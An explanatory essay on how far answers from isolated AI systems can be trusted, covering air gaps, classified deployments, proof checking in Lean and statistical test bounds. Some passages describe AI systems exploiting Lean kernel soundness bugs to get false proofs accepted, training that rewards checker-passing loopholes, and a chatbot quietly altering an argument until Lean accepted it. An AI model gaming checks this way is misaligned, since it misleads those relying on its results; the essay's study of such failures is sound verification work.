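# How far the outputs of an isolated AI system can be trusted, and which checks establish it

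## What isolation secures and what it leaves open

An isolated computer system has no network connection to the outside while it runs, or at least its operators believe it has none. Most isolated systems also have restricted input, meaning data reach them only through a channel that the operators choose and control. Engineers have long built such systems to hold military secrets and run power stations. Some now run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and isolation settles only a small part of the question of how far users can rely on their answers.

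The classic form of isolation is the air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. In the glossary's example, a person carries a disk from one computer to another. Any data on the disk still reaches the second computer. A data diode restricts a channel without manual transfer by letting data pass in only one direction.

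A claim of isolation also has to specify where the boundary is. A classified network connects many machines, so a model running there may be unreachable from the public internet while thousands of people can still give it documents. Some boundaries are also incomplete. A computer with its network cable unplugged may still have a working wireless adapter, and operators have run tests in environments they wrongly believed were sealed.

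People isolate AI systems for several reasons, of which secrecy is the best documented. In May 2026 the US military announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026), and Level 7 is a semi-official term. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that commercial models were in use on classified systems by September. The nuclear weapons laboratories had started earlier. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network.

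Security is a second reason, since intruders cannot reach a disconnected control system over a network. Researchers also isolate models to test whether they can work out an answer, because a model with web access may look it up instead. Finally, some writers on AI safety have proposed confining a very capable system to answering questions, so that any mistakes or bad aims it has can affect the world only through what people do with its answers. Secrecy depends on what leaves the system and a clean test mostly on what enters it, but none of these purposes concerns whether the answers are correct.

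### How a language model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software works through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Further training then shapes how the model responds to questions. After that the weights normally stay fixed.

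A user supplies a prompt, which is the question together with any documents attached to it. The program cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, running on particular chips, computes a score for every token that could come next. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

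where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operators choose. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

Suppose a program must choose between two tokens, a right one with a score of 2 and a wrong one with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the right token has a probability of about 0.88, so a program that samples at random will write the wrong one roughly 12 times in 100. Always choosing the token with the highest score prevents this error, but if training left the wrong token with the higher score, the program will make the same error on every run.

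Isolation does not rule out faults in the weights, the prompt or the run. The training text may have contained errors, or someone may have tampered with the weights before the operators installed them. The prompt may include an out-of-date table, a scan with a missing page, or a document in which an outsider planted instructions before an authorised person carried it in on a disk. During the run, the operators may have loaded last month's weights by mistake, a memory fault may change a number, or small rounding differences may change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. A bad choice early on can make the rest of the output worse, because the model continues from its own earlier words.

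It matters to a checker whether an error is in the prompt or in the weights. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models in classified settings had been answering questions about classified documents supplied in the prompt, which left their weights unchanged. The Pentagon was planning to also train copies of the models on such data in accredited data centres. An error in a prompt affects only the answers that draw on that prompt, but an error trained into the weights can surface in any later answer, and reading through the weights will rarely reveal it.

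Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes the difficulty as one of evidence. Engineers trust traditional systems because they can prove things about them and know their limits. Systems that learn from data get their behaviour from millions of parameters, with no explicit rules for a reviewer to check. For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, or one failure in more than eleven thousand years of continuous running on a single machine. He considers this impossible with AI components at present. He has systems such as self-driving cars in mind, and a system whose answers an expert reads before anyone acts on them could tolerate a much higher failure rate.

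Reliability is the probability that a system gives acceptable outputs over a stated range of inputs and a stated period of use. A claim about reliability therefore has to include the range and the period, both of which "ninety-nine per cent accurate" omits.

### Three claims in one question

Someone who asks whether an output can be trusted may be asking about any of three claims. The narrowest is execution integrity, which means that the output is what the named program produces from the named input. The second is that the program does what it should. A specification is the written statement of what a correct output is, and verification means showing that a system or an output meets it. The third is that outputs which meet the specification are also right about the world and fit for their use. Showing this is called validation.

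A builder's merchant uses an offline desktop program to prepare a quote for 40 bags of cement at 6.50 each, and the program gives 260. The computer ran the program properly, and the result meets the specification, which defines a quote as the listed price times the quantity. But 6.50 was last year's price. The merchant now charges 7.20, so the quote should have been 288. Running the program again or proving that it multiplies correctly will not reveal the error, so somebody has to check a current price list.

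If the output came from the program, the program meets its specification, and the specification and its data fit the world, then the answer is right. Without all three claims, the answer may still be right, but only by luck as far as anyone can tell.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three doubts a user may have: whether the program reflects what a person wanted, whether it is running on the inputs the user supposes, and whether the output came from that program and those inputs. The last two concern execution integrity, and special hardware or cryptographic proofs can answer them to a high standard. The first falls under both verification and validation. The survey illustrates the limits of the technical guarantees with a weather report. A trusted computer can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining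 in New York, although the survey notes that a trustworthy source is often a strong reason to believe the data.

Validation can also expire. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), an AI agent helps a user called Oma renew her passport, checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record stays in the agent's working text and is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify sending the new one. On the paper's formal account, a claim counts as reliable only if it has support at three levels: the accepted facts of the domain, the sources, and the messages selected for the task. Whoever builds the application has to supply the accepted facts, and the framework does not check them. So even a sound proof of this kind, carried out on an isolated machine, will rest on outdated facts, such as last year's price list, if the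 builder supplied them.

### The benefits and the price

As long as the isolation holds, no new data reach the system from outside while it runs, so nobody can slip it a forged web page halfway through a task. It also cannot send an email, place an order or break into another computer. It can still affect the world through a person who reads its answer and acts on it, but that person has a chance to stop and think first.

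The third benefit, that errors are easier to trace, gets less attention and may be the most useful for judging outputs. When an isolated system gives a wrong answer, investigators have to check the weights, the prompt, the software, the hardware and the operators' handling. With a connected system, they would also have to check every page it fetched and every outside service it called, some of which will have changed since. Operators of an isolated system can, in principle, keep a copy of everything that went in. Isolation does not make errors less likely, however, except those whose cause would have come in over the network.

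Isolation also prevents the system from looking anything up, so it has only its training, which ended on some date, and whatever material its operators bring in. If a maintenance engineer asks whether a manufacturer has recalled a certain part and the system has no recall notice in its material, the notice may not exist, or it may have come out last week. Alglave and Cousot keep these cases apart in their logic, where failing to derive a claim does not amount to deriving its negation. A fluent answer can easily obscure this distinction. Experiments on assistants without search tools give some idea of how much they lose by not being able to look things up.

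Isolation also limits which models people can use. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* describes, from the vendor's announcement, a portable device for the US military that gives connected users access to models in the cloud and leaves disconnected users with those stored locally. One anonymous US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. However, the official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, and blamed missing features, such as the inability to build agents or to use the model inside an inbox. The account is weak evidence about the effects of isolation, but it suggests why operators come under pressure to open another channel.

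### Testing without an answer key

The obvious way to check whether a system answers correctly is to compare its outputs with reference answers, which are known to be right from another source. Software testers call that source an oracle, and they have worried for decades about what to do without one.

Course slides by COINSE, a software engineering research group, call a program non-testable if nobody can write an oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct) for it, or if finding one would take an impractical amount of effort. One example is a program written to answer an unsolved question, since testers who already knew the answer wouldn't have needed the program. Other programs produce more output than is practical to check. In some cases, people serve as the oracle and judge the output badly because they misunderstand the program.

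All of these arise with language models. A user may ask for a forecast, then for a summary of two thousand pages, then for advice in a field where the user cannot tell good advice from bad. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists the ageing of plutonium among the subjects that researchers will study on Venado. Some questions about how a metal will behave decades from now have no known answer to check against, and the laboratory's announcement does not describe how staff will check the results. Isolation can make checking harder still, since secrecy limits how many outside experts may look at a question.

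Testers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. The cosine of any angle lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong, as DevelopSense, a testing consultancy, points out. A tester can also write a second program separately and compare the outputs. If a question has one right answer and the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Or the tester can check a known relation between answers, such as that narrowing a search should never produce more results. Each method also misses some errors. An output of 0.5 passes the cosine test whether or not it is correct, and two programs can share a mistake.

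*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as fallible aids to a decision, which can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm on a right one. Suppose that 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and that a check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones but also flags 5 per cent of the right ones. It will flag 67 answers, of which 49 are right, and let two wrong ones through. That would be a good check for many purposes, but measuring those two percentages requires a batch of answers already marked right or wrong by other means, so the check does not remove the need for reference answers.

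Four kinds of evidence bear on these matters, and they differ in what they can show. A mathematical result holds for every case that meets its assumptions. It can establish that a short check is enough to confirm a certain kind of answer, or how many passed tests are needed to support a stated failure rate, but not whether a particular machine meets the assumptions. A controlled experiment can identify a cause by changing one thing, such as access to a search tool or the type of chip, and measuring the effect. The result applies to the models and tasks tested, and models change quickly. Audits check whether a test's reference answers were right, whether the model had seen the questions in training, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. They are better at casting doubt on a high score than at providing new reasons to trust a model. Case reports from systems in use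 can prove that a failure happens in practice, and often show how it came about. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because hardly anyone counts successful uses and nobody can report unnoticed errors.

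## Theory: checking a single answer without trusting its source

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. A person who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in turn reaches 83 on the 23rd division, while someone who is given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get larger. Nobody has published a practical way to factorise a well-chosen number of 600 digits on ordinary computers, yet a laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

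Multiplying the proposed factors of a number gives the same result whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model with tampered weights. Users who can check an answer this way do not need to know who built the system or whether it ran properly. Computer scientists have found such checks for many other kinds of question. Each check still requires trusting something, though usually something much smaller than the system that gave the answer.

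### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the arithmetic inside a language model. The schoolbook method for computing the product *C* = *AB* of two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns combines every row of *A* with every column of *B*, which takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check *C* without repeating that work. The checker draws a list *r* of random zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always agree.

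Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a faulty system returns 51 in place of 50. Four draws are possible:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

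The draw (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column, which contains the error, by zero. Two of the four draws miss the error, so one round misses it with probability 1/2.

A wrong product of any size passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some nonzero entry *d<sub>ij</sub>*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that do not involve *r<sub>j</sub>*. Whatever the other random entries are, changing *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes this total by *d<sub>ij</sub>*, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two equally likely values. The probability of passing *k* independent rounds is therefore at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

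For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a trillion multiplications. A round of the test needs at most 300 million, so 20 rounds take less than one per cent of the original work. Faster ways to multiply matrices are known, but the work they require still grows more quickly with *n* than the work required for the check.

Users still have to trust the few lines of code that make the comparison, the machine that runs them, the copies of *A* and *B*, and the random draws. The draws must stay secret until the system has given its answer. If an attacker knew in advance that the draw would be (1, 0), any numbers in the second column would pass the test. When the tables contain rounded decimals, the two sides differ slightly even for a correct product, so the tester must choose a tolerance and will miss any smaller errors. Similar tests exist for products of polynomials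 and some other algebraic questions, but the method has few uses outside algebra.

### Program checkers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of a program that checks another program's answers. Their checker receives an input *x* and may run the suspect program *P* on *x* and on other inputs of its choice. With high probability, the checker must approve the answer if *P* is right on every input and report a fault if *P* is wrong on *x*. When *P* is right on *x* but wrong elsewhere, the definition allows either verdict, so approval supports only the answer for *x*. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take less time than solving the problem, which prevents it from being a second copy of the program with the same mistakes.

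In their best-known example, *P* decides whether two wiring diagrams, *G* and *H*, are the same diagram with the nodes renamed. If *P* answers "same", the checker uses further runs of *P* to work out the renaming node by node, then compares every wire. If *P* answers "different", the checker tosses a coin, copies *G* on heads or *H* on tails, renames the copy's nodes at random, and runs *P* on the copy and *G*. If the diagrams differ, a correct program will answer "same" after heads and "different" after tails. If they are the same, the renamed copy gives no information about the toss, so *P*'s answer can match it only half the time. Ten tosses catch a wrong "different" with a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024.

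The definition treats *P* as a fixed program whose answer to one question does not depend on earlier questions. A language model breaks this assumption if the earlier questions are still in its prompt. Operators of an isolated system can mostly restore the assumption by clearing the prompt and restarting the model between runs. Blum and Kannan found checkers for sorting, greatest common divisors and several matrix and group problems. All these problems have exact mathematical definitions, unlike a request to summarise a report.

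### Answers that come with a certificate

A programmer who can change the program can more simply make it output a certificate along with the answer. Given 252 and 198, a program that computes greatest common divisors would return 18, with the numbers 4 and −5 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. This check does not depend on how the program found 4 and −5.

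Users have to trust the checker and the short mathematical argument that a valid certificate implies a right answer. *Keel* (2026) shows how far proofs can reduce what they must trust. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if a built-in verifier can establish that they are safe. *Keel* describes a program inside that core that checks certificates of safety. The paper gives machine-checked proofs that the checker's logic is sound, that it does not leak memory and that its running time grows only in proportion to its input. The developers used the AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to write much of the code and the proofs. They say they do not rely on either for correctness, because separate software checked every proof.

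A short certificate can often show that a solution works but not that no better one exists. If a system claims that an 80-kilometre delivery route visits every stop, a driver can confirm this with a map. But nobody knows a kind of certificate for the claim that no shorter route exists that is always short. Some certificates are enormous. When Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about colouring whole numbers in 2016, their computer proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too much for a person to read, but a program could still check it.

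### Interactive proofs

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, which replace the fixed certificate with an exchange of messages. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover whose power may be unlimited. The prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but however it replies, it has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

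A small example shows how weak the verifier can be. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + *x* + 2*y*, and suppose the prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 10 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9.

1. The verifier requests the total with *x* left open. The true formula is 5*x* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To defend 10, the prover has to send another formula, such as 6*x* + 2.
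2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 4. The false formula gives 26, so the prover must now defend the claim that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 26, when the true value is 22.
3. The prover sends a formula in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 26, such as 14*y* + 6.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7. The formula gives 104, but the verifier works out *g*(4, 7) directly, gets 102 and rejects the claim.

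Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing each random pick, and at most about a 2 per cent chance of passing the whole exchange. Practical versions use far larger ranges. The verifier could have added up the values for these four cases unaided. With 30 variables there are more than a billion cases, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of *g*.

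Adi Shamir built on this technique in 1990 to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. However, the prover may need that long to prepare its replies. Users must first state the question in exact mathematical form, and they must trust the verifier's program and its random numbers. Cryptographers have since developed the idea into short proofs that a computer ran a specified program, and it also inspired experiments in which AI models argue before a judge.

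### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, a complete formal proof is a certificate for almost any theorem. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions and proofs as code. It represents a statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that *P* implies *Q* is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A small program called the kernel works out the type of the proof and rejects the proof if that type does not match the statement.

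Lean also has automation that searches for proofs and fills in steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users do not need to trust this automation, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof it produces. The same applies to a proof from a language model, isolated or not. Users still have to trust the kernel, the axioms the proof starts from, and the match between the formal statement and what somebody meant to prove.

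Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one lets a proof treat related objects as the same object. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) relies on exactly these three. It also computes the data independently in Python and compares the results in 3,524 separate certificates.

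Other proofs require more trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) assumes two published results without proving them in Lean, and runs 25 checking programs outside the kernel because the calculations are so large. A reader therefore has to trust Lean's compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, as well as the kernel. The proof also uses factorisations and other data from external software, but checks them first, so an error in that software cannot lead to a false theorem being accepted.

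Even with a perfect kernel, a proof can be trusted only if the axioms are consistent. If they led to a contradiction, every statement would have a proof. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that this applies to Lean's theory. Consistency is enough to trust a theorem that a program never does something harmful. If the theorem were false, some finite run of the program would do the harm, and the theory could prove that it did, contradicting the theorem. For more complicated theorems, the reader has to make the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements. Mathematicians have used very similar axioms for about a century without meeting a contradiction, so this is probably the least worrying of the three.

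The formal statement needs more attention because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses, the kernel checks only the proof. For instance, Lean's natural numbers cannot go below zero, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Someone who formalises a rule about bank balances with these numbers can prove that no account is ever overdrawn. The proof is valid, but the statement does not describe real balances, which can be negative. A person who understands both the code and the subject has to check that the statement matches the intended claim, which is easiest when the statement is short. The main theorem on the Morgan-Mullen conjecture uses only four short definitions of its own.

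### Bugs in the proof checker

In 2026 people and AI systems found several ways to get false proofs past Lean. The important ones were soundness bugs, errors in the kernel that let it accept a proof of a contradiction. Patrick Hulin discovered one of these with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July (Lean release notes, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from sources that may be dishonest.

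Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited another bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a small proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report. This time comparator did not protect against the bug. According to Lean, nanoda, an independently written checker, did not share it. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

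*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness problems that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI, and that an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of a contradiction. Lean's notes also record a false proof that both Lean's kernel and the checker nanoda accepted, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

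*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, cites these events as evidence that the promise of certainty was false from the start. It is right that the kernel's acceptance of a proof does not make the proof certain. But the false proofs in these notes were built to exploit a bug, so they give little reason to doubt a proof by somebody who was not looking for one. The worry is greater with AI systems because developers often train them by rewarding proofs that pass the checker, which can favour a loophole over a real proof without anyone intending it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that an older bug, outside the kernel, had let through at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The paper recommends using up-to-date versions of Lean and checking the axioms behind every proof. Running several independent checkers also helps,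 since a false proof then has to get past all of them.

### OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI's 2026 releases were the largest trial yet of this way of checking a machine's work. In February the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, an AI system generated the arguments and its staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean.

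On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Human readers have to check the other 58 per cent or so. Infobae does not list them, but one specialist's sample suggests that few results in some areas have formal proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, thought seven of them relevant and found that only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar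 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after their release, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October the company had revised another 14, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, as OpenAI did, while the later Infobae report credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are a little over 2 per cent of the batch, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it includes minor repairs and omits any errors nobody had noticed in the first few days.

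Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks that some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. These failures don't affect the validity of a sound Lean proof, but they would help readers of the other results judge how often the model goes wrong. The batch includes claims on very well-known questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, and mathematicians had not confirmed these claims at the time of release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

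A Lean proof can also leave doubts about the paper that accompanies it. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a 166-page written proof and a formalisation in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two proofs and finds that they do not correspond.

They illustrate the problem with a simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it, but this did not confirm the original argument. The usual procedure for such translations encourages this outcome, because the AI system revises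 its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the written argument.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest Lean theorems need *m* + 5, which makes them weaker. A later bound on pressure differs from its Lean counterpart in both formula and method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues took two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch, which OpenAI has confirmed (Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*). They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

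How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. A mathematician who uses the paper's version of the lemma elsewhere gets no support from Lean, because Lean never checked that version. A Lean proof also doesn't make the argument easier to understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

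Checks of this kind also require access to the proof. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question from theoretical physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it, so no one else can check it yet.

### Limits on deciding what programs do

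Checking a proof takes little computation, but no program can examine every other program and correctly report whether it is safe. This follows from Henry Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns semantic properties, meaning properties of what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

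The proof supposes that a tool could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Given any program *Q*, an engineer could write a new program that runs *Q* in a sandbox, where *Q* cannot touch real files, and then deletes a real file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *Q* finishes, so the tool could be used to determine whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question, known as the halting problem, for every *Q*, so the tool cannot exist.

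Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and engineers often prove things about particular programs, as Keel's developers did with their checker. The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens, since somebody could in principle run it on every possible prompt. However, with 100,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> prompts. The obstacle for such models is the number of prompts, and a clever proof about a particular model might still avoid the need to test them all.

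The theorem also does not rule out a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) study such systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is right, however often it abstains. A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. A human-level reasoning system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The result holds for checking whether programs finish, for planning, and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

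In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is an AI system that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. It classifies programs as "well-behaved" if they finish on every input. The proof constructs a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If *A* answers "well-behaved", *G* loops forever and the answer is wrong, so an accurate system can never give this answer about *G*. If it gives any other answer, *G* stops and is therefore well-behaved. People who trust *A* assume that it is accurate, so they can prove that *G* is well-behaved, even though *A* can never give that answer. A longer version of the argument covers systems that use random numbers.

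The result is correct, but it depends heavily on its definitions. "Accurate" means the system never gives a wrong answer, and no developer has shown this for a general-purpose language model. "Trusted" means that people assume the system is accurate, for whatever reason, and if they are mistaken, their proof about *G* fails. The human advantage is also narrow, because *G* runs *A* and then does the opposite of what *A* predicts. A second AI system that *G* does not run could easily give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan answer that a new version of *G* would defeat the second system too. They do not claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

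The difficulty remains under some weaker assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities need only be accurate to within 0.25. Such a system must abstain on some program that finishes with a probability of at least 0.99. In another version, for any time limit *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it does not finish within *T* steps, but an accurate system has to run for nearly *T* steps before it can answer. Isolating the system does not remove the difficulty either, because the construction needs only a copy of *A*'s code and no network.

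The theorem sets a limit on systems that people believe without checking. A user who demands a certificate does not have to assume that *A* is accurate, because a valid proof is acceptable even from a system that is often wrong. The limit then applies to the checker. If *A* is a program that answers "well-behaved" only when it has found a proof that Lean accepts, people who trust Lean can see that *G* finishes, although nobody will find a Lean proof that it does. This matters little in practice, because few users will need to know about a program like *G*.

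### Questions without a short certificate

A checker cannot verify the answers to most everyday questions, because the questions have no exact statement or the evidence does not exist yet. If a system puts the chance of a flood next month at 30 per cent, no simple program can confirm the figure today. Next month's weather will not settle it either, because a flood and a dry month are both compatible with 30 per cent. A long series of forecasts would show whether floods follow about 30 per cent of such warnings, but that would be evidence about the system's record and would not certify any single forecast.

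Advice combines facts with forecasts and values. A clinic might ask an isolated system whether to replace an ageing scanner this year. A program can check the sums in the answer, and a member of staff can check that the warranty contains the clause the answer quotes. Neither can confirm that the old scanner would last another two years, or that the clinic should care more about waiting times than about its savings. Similarly, the quotations in a summary of a long report are easy to check against the original, but finding out whether the summary omits something important may take as long as reading the report.

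People can sometimes rewrite a question so that part of the answer can be checked. For example, a hospital can write down its rules on rest periods and cover, ask for a rota instead of advice on staffing, and use a short program to check the rota against the rules. If the rota passes, the staff know that it follows the rules, whichever system wrote it. The program will not find mistakes in the rules themselves, such as a missing requirement that someone on the night shift can intubate a patient.

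## Theory: what a record of passed tests supports

When no program can confirm an answer, users have to judge the system by how it did on other questions. A clinic might ask an assistant 3,000 questions, have doctors mark every answer, and find no mistakes. The assistant may still make mistakes, but finding none in 3,000 answers limits how often it can be making them.

### The zero-failure bound

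Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p*, and that the tests are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time satisfies

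(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Passing *n* tests without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Marking time at five minutes an answer |
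|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

A tester who sees one mistake needs about 4,740 tests to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 if there are no mistakes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to safety benchmarks, which are sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. If a model refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular benchmark, the bound puts its failure rate on prompts of that kind below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. The same result barely helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who had thought these two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50 to 44 per cent.

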